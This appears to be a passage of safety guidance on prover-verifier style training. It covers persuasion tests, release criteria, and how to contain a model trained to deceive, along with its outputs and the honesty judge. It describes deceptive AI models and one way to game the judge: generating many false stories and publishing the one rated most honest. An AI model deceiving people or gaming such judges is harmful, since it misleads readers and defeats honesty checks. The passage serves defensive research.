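- The developer should also ask the model outright to persuade people of harmless false claims, and count refusals and corrections separately from failed attempts. If the weights will be public, this test should use a copy with the refusals trained away.

Participants need a full explanation after the test, including the correct answers. Before the test, a developer should decide what result would block release. A reasonable rule is to hold the model back if people accept more wrong answers than before and the gap between how often they accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones hasn't widened.

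### What to do with the deceiver

The simplest precaution is to give the deceptive role its own weights from the start, so that releasing the honest generator doesn't also release the deceptive one. If one model has played both roles, the developer can take a fresh copy of the starting model and train it only on the helpful role's correct answers. People should then test it with the old sneaky prompt and variations on it to check that it deceives no better than the starting model.

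The deceiver is still useful as a source of difficult examples, which new judges need, as the later verifiers in the prover-verifier game did. The developer can keep its weights under restricted access and delete them when the work is finished.

The deceiver's outputs also need protection. Dalmiere and colleagues made a small model more persuasive by training it on persuasive arguments, so a public archive of successful deceptions could be useful training data for someone else. Hackenburg and colleagues got no gain from similar training, which makes this less certain. Even so, a developer can share a few examples for research without publishing the whole archive.

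The judge is also a risk, because someone with a copy could write a hundred versions of a false story and publish the one it rates most honest, much as Hackenburg and colleagues selected the most persuasive reply. Keeping the judge entirely private would stop readers from using it. An online service that limits how many drafts each account can submit would let readers check articles and would slow down anyone searching for a lie that passes.
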